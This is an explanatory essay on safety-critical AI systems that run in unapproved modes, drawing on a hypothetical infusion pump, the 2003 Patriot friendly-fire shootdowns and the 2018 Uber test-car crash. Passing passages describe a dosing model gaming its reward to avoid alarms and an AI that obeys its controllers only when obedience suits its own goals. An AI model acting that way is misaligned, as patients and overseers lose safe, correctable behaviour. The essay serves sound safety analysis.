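# When a safety-critical AI system runs in a way its designers did not intend or nobody approved

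## Who decides what a safety-critical AI system may do

A safety-critical system is one whose behavior can kill or injure people or seriously damage property. Examples include aircraft flight controls, chemical-plant controllers, car brakes and many medical devices. A growing number of these systems contain artificial intelligence, usually a machine-learning model, which is software whose behavior comes from patterns in training data instead of rules a programmer wrote. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the established process for engineering such systems. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, write safety requirements, build and test against them, and then monitor the system in service.

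Most of those steps take place before a customer gets the product. Other people then decide where to use it, which functions to switch on and how strict its limits should be, often without the original engineers present. Together, all these decisions determine what the system is allowed to do, though the people who make them may never meet.

### A pump with a learned dosing module

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A hypothetical version has a learned dosing module, a model that reads the patient's blood pressure every few seconds and calculates how much norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, the pump should deliver. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump on the market, though their expert panel proposed dynamic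 dose adjustment as a future use.

The software company that trains the dosing model is its developer. The pump manufacturer that builds the model into its own product is the integrator, and is also a developer of the pump as a whole. The hospital that buys the pumps and decides what they may do on its wards is the deployer, and the nurse at the bedside is the operator. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), an article on legal liability, divides machine learning into similar layers: someone chooses the objective, someone selects the training data, a deployer picks the audience and the guardrails, a user types a request, and someone has to watch what happens afterward. Hilbert uses the layers to apportion blame after a harm, but they also show how many chances there are for one party to make a decision without taking account of another's.

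A system's intended use is the developer's statement of the purpose, users and conditions it is meant for. The pump is intended for adults in intensive care who have an arterial line, a catheter used to measure blood pressure continuously. European Union law separately defines a similar term, "intended purpose", and engineers working on automated driving call the stated conditions the operational design domain.

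An operating mode is one of the distinct ways a system can run. The pump has three. In manual mode the nurse sets the rate, in advisory mode the module proposes a rate and the nurse confirms it, and in automatic mode the module changes the rate by itself. Real pumps already have modes of this sort. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pump usually has a drug library, which holds standard concentrations and dose limits. A "soft" limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a "hard" limit forces the nurse to reprogram the pump or run it without the library's checks. Running the pump without those checks is called "basic mode", and 542,051 of the 13.7 million infusions in the paper's data ran that way. The share of infusions that used the library ranged from 73 to 99 percent across hospital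 data sets, so the same product gave quite different protection depending on who used it.

The limits are safeguards, meaning components or rules that prevent or reduce harm. The pump's configuration consists of these limits, the software versions, thresholds, permissions and mode.

Authorization is a decision that a system may operate in a given way, made by someone entitled to make it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it for information systems as a senior official's decision to allow operation and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. If somebody removes one of those controls, the system is no longer the one the official approved, even though the signed approval is still on file.

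Any such system therefore has four descriptions, and they need not match.

| Description | Who is responsible for it | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | Developer and integrator | Adults in intensive care with an arterial line |
| As approved | Regulator, then the hospital's drug committee | The regulator allows all three modes; the committee allows only manual and advisory |
| As configured | The hospital's technicians and pharmacists | The model version, mode and dose limits they selected and believe to be in place |
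| As running | Often nobody in particular | What the pump at bed 12 is doing at ten past three in the morning |

### How the descriptions come apart

Suppose the committee approves advisory mode for "critically ill adults". That wording covers a step-down ward where patients have no arterial line and a cuff measures their blood pressure every fifteen minutes. The model performs the same calculation there as in the developer's tests, but on readings up to fifteen minutes old. Although no component is faulty, the hospital has approved a use the developer never intended.

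Differences between the approved and configured descriptions are harder to notice. For example, a technician setting up forty new pumps might load the manufacturer's default profile, which makes automatic mode available. The committee had ruled out that mode, but the workshop never received its minutes.

A hospital can also have good reasons to configure a system differently from its design. For example, the developer may set a narrow limit on how far the module can change the rate in one step, to contain the model's known errors, and the hospital's pharmacists may widen it because it keeps setting off alarms. Hospitals do face pressure to reduce alarms. Souza and colleagues found that staff overrode 96.4 percent of the warnings they were able to override. High override rates often point to warnings that call for no action, although the data could not establish which overrides were clinically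 right. A pharmacist who widens such a limit may improve care, but may also remove a safeguard the developer was relying on.

Hospitals have their best figures on the gap between configured and running settings, because infusion pumps do not all receive a new drug library when it is released. *Unintended patient safety risks due to wireless smart infusion pump library update delays* followed 25 library releases at one health system over two years. Half the pumps needed at least six days to update, and 80 percent needed fifteen days or more. In each of the three hospitals, staff programmed at least 16 percent of infusions with outdated limits. The researchers found two infusions, one of the sedative propofol and one of potassium chloride, in which the current library would have raised an alert but the old one did not. They reported these as cases of potential harm, not injury. A better-run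 program can reduce update delays but not eliminate them. According to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, Parkview Health typically updates 75 percent of its pumps within 72 hours, then has to find the pumps in storage units and ambulances.

Few of the people involved know about the delay. In *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, only 18 percent of respondents knew that a pump may not have the newest drug library even when it is switched on. More than half thought the update process was effective.

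A running system can also leave its approved mode by itself. The invented pump could have a fallback that switches it to automatic mode if the nurse does not answer a proposal within two minutes and the patient's pressure keeps falling. It would stay in that mode until someone touched the screen. The settings file would still read "advisory", and the committee would believe that automatic mode is never in use. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, call this an indirect mode change, one the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. Their example is an aircraft's flight management system that levels off and enters an overspeed mode when the plane descends too fast. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the display of the current mode does not change. They based the system on an airliner's pilot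 guide but invented many of its details, so the example illustrates a kind of design flaw and is not evidence about a particular aircraft.

The remaining two descriptions are the intended one and the running one. A nurse wheels the patient, with the pump attached, to a scanner. On the way, the pressure sensor hangs below the heart and reads too high, so the module lowers the dose. The sensor works and the model's arithmetic is correct, but the developer designed the module for a patient lying still in a bed.

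### Neither a malfunction nor a wrong goal

A malfunction is a departure from specification, such as a motor that sticks or a program that crashes. Repairing or replacing the part fixes it. None of the examples above is a malfunction in this sense, because replacing the pump at bed 12 with a perfect copy, settings included, would change nothing in any of them.

Misalignment occurs when an AI model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. For example, if a company wanted a model to keep blood pressure stable by dosing a drug that raises it, but rewarded the model for avoiding alarms, the model might learn to keep doses high because low pressure sets off more alarms than high pressure does. The model would have this fault in every hospital and every operating mode, and the company would need to retrain it to fix the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment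 as making loss of control more likely, meaning a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report adds that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

A safety-critical AI system can run in an unapproved mode without a fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers cases with and without one. In one scenario, an AI has goals its designer did not intend and obeys its controllers only when obedience does not interfere with those goals. The paper also points out that a layered control system can create risk even when every component behaves as intended.

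The two problems interact in practice. In advisory mode, a nurse can catch a badly trained model's errors before they reach the patient, but automatic mode removes that check. The less certain a developer is about what a model has learned, the more important it is that the system runs in an approved mode.

### Leveson's systems view of accidents

Safety engineers have a theory that fits these cases, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), where she argued that the usual way of explaining accidents, as a chain of failures each triggering the next, works poorly for systems full of software. Under STAMP, engineers state the constraints that keep a system out of dangerous states, for instance that the power must never be on while the access door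 is open. An accident means that the people and machines responsible for a constraint did not enforce it, and investigators ask why.

On this view, a part is not safe or unsafe by itself. One can measure a valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But Leveson considers it meaningless to call the valve "safe" without describing the plant around it.

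Leveson, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, says that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. The controller may be a thermostat, a nurse, a hospital committee or a regulator. STAMP, her accident model, arranges controllers in levels, with legislatures and regulators at the top, company management below them, and operators and automated controllers nearest the physical process. Orders and limits travel down, and reports on whether they took effect travel up. Each level can do its job only if its model of the level below is correct, and Leveson holds that accidents most often come from a mismatch between a controller's model and the system's actual state. In one of her examples, which she notes has really happened, a pilot thinks the aircraft is in speed mode after the computer has switched to open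 descent mode. The pilot then gives a command that is reasonable for speed mode but wrong for open descent.

The hospital's drug committee is a controller in this sense. It has a goal (no automatic dosing), a means (an instruction to the technicians) and a model (the belief that the pumps are in advisory mode). It lacks the fourth item, feedback, because nothing in the hospital shows the committee which mode each pump is in.

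A status report that tracks the wrong thing is little better than none. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, the entry "update sent" in a server log doesn't show which library the pump is using, which is what the pharmacist needs to know.

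A correct understanding of a system can go out of date when one part changes without matching changes elsewhere, which Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which Leveson (2026) analyzes at length in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, involved both asynchronous evolution and a configuration problem. Workers were restarting a reactor after maintenance. Its automated control system had settings for normal operation, gave the operators almost no help during start-up, and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure climbed. A protection device shut to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and so trapped the gas. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had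 repeated them. No physical control failed until the vessels burst. The settings were only one cause among many, since the operators also lacked training and had poor instructions. The accident report does not explain the decision to leave start-up out of the control system's configuration.

STAMP is widely used in aviation and defense, but it is uncertain whether it finds more hazards than older methods. Leveson herself writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and Barrett and colleagues caution that no technique guarantees a complete list. STAMP is still a way to ask who was supposed to know which mode a system was in, and how they were supposed to find out, whether or not it finds more hazards.

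### Fixed rules and learned models

Several of the best-documented cases, including the Patriot missile battery of 2003, involve automation that follows fixed rules and learns nothing. They are relevant to AI because the gap is between the people who approve a mode and the people who select it, and how the software works makes little difference to that. Today's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other programs) also have modes. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines four modes of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent: Default, Auto-edit, Plan and Yolo. They range from planning without making changes to acting without asking permission. Each can run with or without a second model that reviews actions, which makes eight configurations.

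Software agents are also easier to change than pumps. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls it "authority drift" when someone gives an agent a new tool or a password that grants more access, or removes an approval step, without changing the model or the code. *KYA* (2026), which proposes a monitoring layer for agents, adds that a one-line edit to the standing instructions can change what an agent does without leaving a trace in its behavior logs. It also uses the term "mode-vs-config gap" for one of the mismatches described above, the difference between the human oversight that a configuration declares and the oversight that people actually exercise.

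An approval gives less assurance when the system is learned. Hilbert observes that the programmer of a fixed-rule system knows what it will produce, while the engineer who trains a model does not. The National Academies similarly note that training data specify how a learned component should behave, but always incompletely. Approval of a learned system must therefore rely on tests, and a test covers only the configuration in which somebody ran it. An engineer could read a fixed-rule pump's code to work out what automatic mode would do on the step-down ward, but the hospital would have to test the learned module there.

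The comparison fits general-purpose models least well, because their developers do not know in advance what people will build with them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that the people who build applications on these models must do the hazard analysis. That leaves the work to integrators and deployers, who know the setting, such as a hospital ward, but did not train the model.

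## The Patriot missile battery of 2003: an order given without knowing the mode

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a battery as a set of launchers, a radar and a control station. Computers calculate the speed, height and path of objects in the air and label each one as a friendly plane, a hostile plane or some type of missile. Raytheon develops Patriot, the Army deploys it, and its operators are the soldiers at the screens and the officers who direct them from battalion headquarters. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. In the second case, an officer gave a fatal order that would have been harmless if the system had been in its other mode.

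### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, calls semi-automatic operation "in-the-loop" control because people make the main decisions. He calls automatic operation "on-the-loop" or supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. The modes differ most when the operator does nothing. A distracted crew may let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the same crew will shoot at whatever the computer has labeled hostile.

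An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic-missile system, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, the computer did most of the rest. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for a war in which the country would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement once it was under way.

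Before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, some of its officers wanted automatic to be the normal mode. Studies that Hawley worked on found the firing logic too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first tactical guidance was therefore not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the product because it was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency. Crews could select it with a switch, and Hawley mentions no lock that would have enforced the guidance.

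### How the 1991 Gulf War changed practice

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in 1991, crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on that mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses in which Patriot had misidentified friendly aircraft.

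Patriot's success was in doubt. President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's employees that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but according to MIT Technology Review, a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that the true figure was at most four out of 47. The argument went on for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's two official studies and a critical analysis by two MIT scientists. Even the Army's figures would have been poor grounds for trusting automatic mode around friendly aircraft, because they counted hits on enemy missiles, and the near misses were better evidence on that question.

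Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against the new practice, but it had no effect. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. A second account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), describes developers and users moving gradually toward supervisory control as each upgrade added automation. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Hawley does not identify any decision that lifted the original guidance. The practice the Army in effect approved had moved away from what the early studies supported, and it is hard to say who approved the change.

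### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 a Tornado was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer labeled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry that followed. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq had, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the jet's IFF equipment had failed without warning its crew. The battery's computer also lacked a simpler set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters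 only by radio through a neighboring unit.

The crew launched under the rules for self-defense. The British board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have relabeled the track if they had waited, because the jet's path was changing. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to check the data again in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

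The British summary lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, where "autonomous" means that the battery was cut off from headquarters. It does not give the firing mode, and it describes the launch as the crew's decision. This account weakens any argument that semi-automatic mode alone would have prevented the accident, because an operator who authorizes every target the computer labels hostile provides little more protection than automatic mode does.

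The broad criteria and the missing codes made the Tornado's loss partly a configuration problem.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. Semi-automatic mode would have provided one, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby instead. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. The arrangement gave four possible combinations:

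| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the two modes had the same result. In semi-automatic mode, bringing the launchers out of standby only prepared them to fire, but in automatic mode it removed the last barrier to firing.

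On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command center, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

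There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that neighboring batteries had picked up one another's radar signals and their computers had matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. If he is right, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference could have misled them all.

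The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer was already tracking a target, so the first available launcher fired at it. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that finds its target with its own seeker and destroys it by collision. There was no missile, so they homed in on the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

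Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director did not know the batteries' mode or forgot, in the rush, what "ready" would do in that mode. A display of each battery's mode would have helped in the first case, but might not have in the second. Leveson's pilot, who mistook the aircraft's mode, made the same kind of error. The batteries ran as commanders had configured them until the order came. Raising the launchers then made them differ from the system commanders had approved, because they would no longer wait for a second look.

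The accounts of the order differ. In the Post's version of the official summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley. Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had traveled with the Patriot battalion before the shoot-down, cites unnamed sources who described an order to bring the launchers up, which "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. The official summary may be a shorter description of the same order, since Hawley himself considers that order equivalent to a command to fire. Recordings cannot settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

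Riggs also found that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen the false tracks before the invasion. In an internal report, the Army complained that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs's team watched false missiles appear on the battalion's screens in the weeks before the war, while Raytheon's trainer explained that he could not reproduce them for practice.

### Who was at fault

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director, reasoning that enough evidence was available after the launch for him to have aborted the missiles. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged, amid a widespread but mistaken belief that the system was reliable. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline no one.

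Some evidence favors the board. Riggs's sources told him that the crew of another battery, about 100 miles farther back, saw the second F/A-18 turn into a missile symbol on their screen and had orders to launch. The officers checked the flight data first and held their fire. The information needed to catch the error was therefore available, at least to a crew with more time. The crew near Karbala believed they were seconds from being hit, and their battery's missiles launched before anyone could check the target's speed.

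The board blamed one man, but Hawley reports that it also criticized training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. That criticism is hard to reconcile with reprimanding an officer who had gone through the same training.

Hawley is one well-placed insider. He led the laboratory's review after the shoot-downs, read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. He had predicted trouble in 1992, which gives him a reason to center his account on automation and training. The inquiry reports he draws on are classified, so outsiders cannot check how he uses them.

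The nearest thing to an independent check is the unclassified summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. It supports Hawley's account that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It lists this as one of three shortfalls. The others were the poor performance of the encrypted IFF system, which had already shown up in many exercises, and weak links between Patriot and other air defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Better identification might have saved the Tornado in either mode. The summary does not discuss the standby arrangement or the tactical director's order, so Hawley and Riggs's unnamed sources remain the main evidence for the most important step in the F/A-18 case.

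The panel also judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. A slower, more cautious system might not have shot down the jets, but it might also have missed some of those missiles.

### Supervisory control and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. They cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and because the machine does the routine work, they lose the practice they need to take over.

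The rarity of real targets made the job harder. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, against nine enemy missiles. US Patriot units made two mistaken shoot-downs, or about one per 20,000 flights. But they fired on only eleven targets in the whole campaign, so those two mistakes made up 18 percent of their engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, mistakes can make up a large share of the shots even if the error rate per flight is very low.

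Operators can quickly learn to distrust a system. Riggs reports that the day after the battery shot down the F/A-18, its screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers did not believe the display and held back. They were probably right, since Riggs's sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one of the tracks had been a real missile, the same distrust could have led to deaths on the ground.

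Hawley thinks supervisory control demands more expertise than manual control because the operator has to judge when the machine is wrong. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

### What changed afterward

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units in Iraq, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. The units now needed specific permission for each shot, and there is often too little time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The decision did no visible harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. When Hawley was writing in 2017, the Air Force still held engagement authority over Patriot.

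The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but it did not lengthen the courses much. It changed the chain of command so that more people oversaw each decision. Hawley describes a new fire coordination center at battalion level, meant to keep two soldiers in a van from conducting engagements by themselves. The Army tested the center in 2006 together with upgraded software, and mistaken shoot-downs and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for.

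These measures address trust, skill and oversight. None of them specifically ensures that an officer giving an order knows which mode the batteries are in, although the Defense Science Board called for changes to Patriot's displays.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For years the rule was that automated air defenses must remain under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console. The Pentagon issued a broader policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

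The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires two rounds of senior approval for most autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The rule also covers autonomous weapons that have a semi-autonomous mode, in which a person authorizes each shot.

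An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. Patriot's history shows why this rule is useful. The contractor adapted Safeguard's firing logic for Patriot, which put that logic in a new environment, and Patriot later took on a new kind of target, ballistic missiles.

The same rule might not apply to Patriot today, because the directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. One exemption covers human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the intended targets are equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit when the battery is guarding a base from ballistic missiles. Because the exemption depends on intended use, Patriot could still qualify even though it might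 hit a crewed jet by mistake. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement approvals, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

They also remain subject to the directive's rules on design and testing. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operators intend must break it off or prompt the operator for more input. The interface must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. These interface requirements are the most relevant to the F/A-18 case, where an officer expected to take one more step and the system performed it automatically. They would help most if both the headquarters giving the order and the soldiers in the control station could see the display.

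The directive also requires further testing after a system changes, and monitoring for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. The Patriot's surroundings had changed a great deal in 2003. John Pike, a defense analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

The senior reviews still cover development and fielding, but a unit can change how it uses a weapon long afterward. Commanders improvised the standby arrangement as a safeguard during the war, less than two weeks before it failed. No panel in Washington could have reviewed it in time, but a battalion could have rehearsed it by giving the order to raise the launchers during a drill with a simulated target on the screen.

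In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary might manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favors updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The term was also at issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the definition to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which is where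 the error began in both shoot-downs of 2003.

Military doctrine is moving toward supervisory control. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes unpublished targeting guidance from April 2026 that foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. That is roughly the difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

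A department memorandum on counter-drone weapons, summarized in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also tells the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Whether a change is reviewed then depends largely on who decides what is material. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby changed no software and looked like an extra precaution, so a busy staff officer could easily have decided that it needed no review.

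## The Uber test car of 2018: a safeguard switched off and not replaced

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental Uber driving system was controlling the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), this was the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving.

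The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and it does not assign legal blame.

Volvo developed the car and its emergency braking. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group developed the driving system, integrated it into the Volvo and ran the tests, so it was developer, integrator and deployer. Vasquez was the operator. Unlike in the Patriot case, one division made nearly every decision, and it needed only Volvo's cooperation to remove a safeguard.

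### Why Volvo's braking shut off

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. The version on this car could avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, or make them less severe, at speeds up to 43 mph. Uber's driving system had its own cameras, radars and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An operator engaged it by pulling up a red knob and pressing a button behind it. The software would engage only on routes Uber had mapped. Makers of driver assistance for ordinary cars have not always enforced this kind of limit.

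All of Volvo's driver assistance switched off automatically when Uber's system engaged, and was active again whenever a person drove. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. They also said the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between commands if both systems tried to brake.

Volvo had given Uber access to its driver assistance so that the system would deactivate automatically, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. Some accounts leave out Volvo's part. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's automated braking "had been disabled" to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which could suggest that Uber had tampered with Volvo's product. The fear of erratic behavior also seems to concern a separate design choice,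 a delay in Uber's own emergency braking, which Uber explained by the risk of false alarms.

Although Volvo cooperated, Uber made the decision to disable the braking. The NTSB says this in its analysis, and in its formal finding it criticizes Uber for disabling the braking without fully replacing what it could do. Most likely, Uber wanted Volvo's system off during tests and Volvo provided the means. The NTSB does not describe any review by Volvo of what would replace the system.

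The technical conflict between the two systems could be solved. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority in each situation. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

### Action suppression

Uber's system normally changed speed and direction gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 meters per second cubed.

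In an emergency, the system began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back braking while it rechecked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but no alert sounded when this period began.

After that second, the system calculated whether it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

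These rules made emergency braking unlikely in a real emergency. Such a situation by definition called for more braking than the rules allowed, and after the one-second wait the car would be closer to the obstacle. Unless the obstacle moved or the system revised its prediction, a collision that the system could not avoid at the start of the wait was even harder to avoid at the end.

Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to, and sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The records do not show how many followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the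 delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because together they left the operator as almost the only protection.

### From detection to impact

Uber's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead of the car. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

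| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
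| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing is due to start |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

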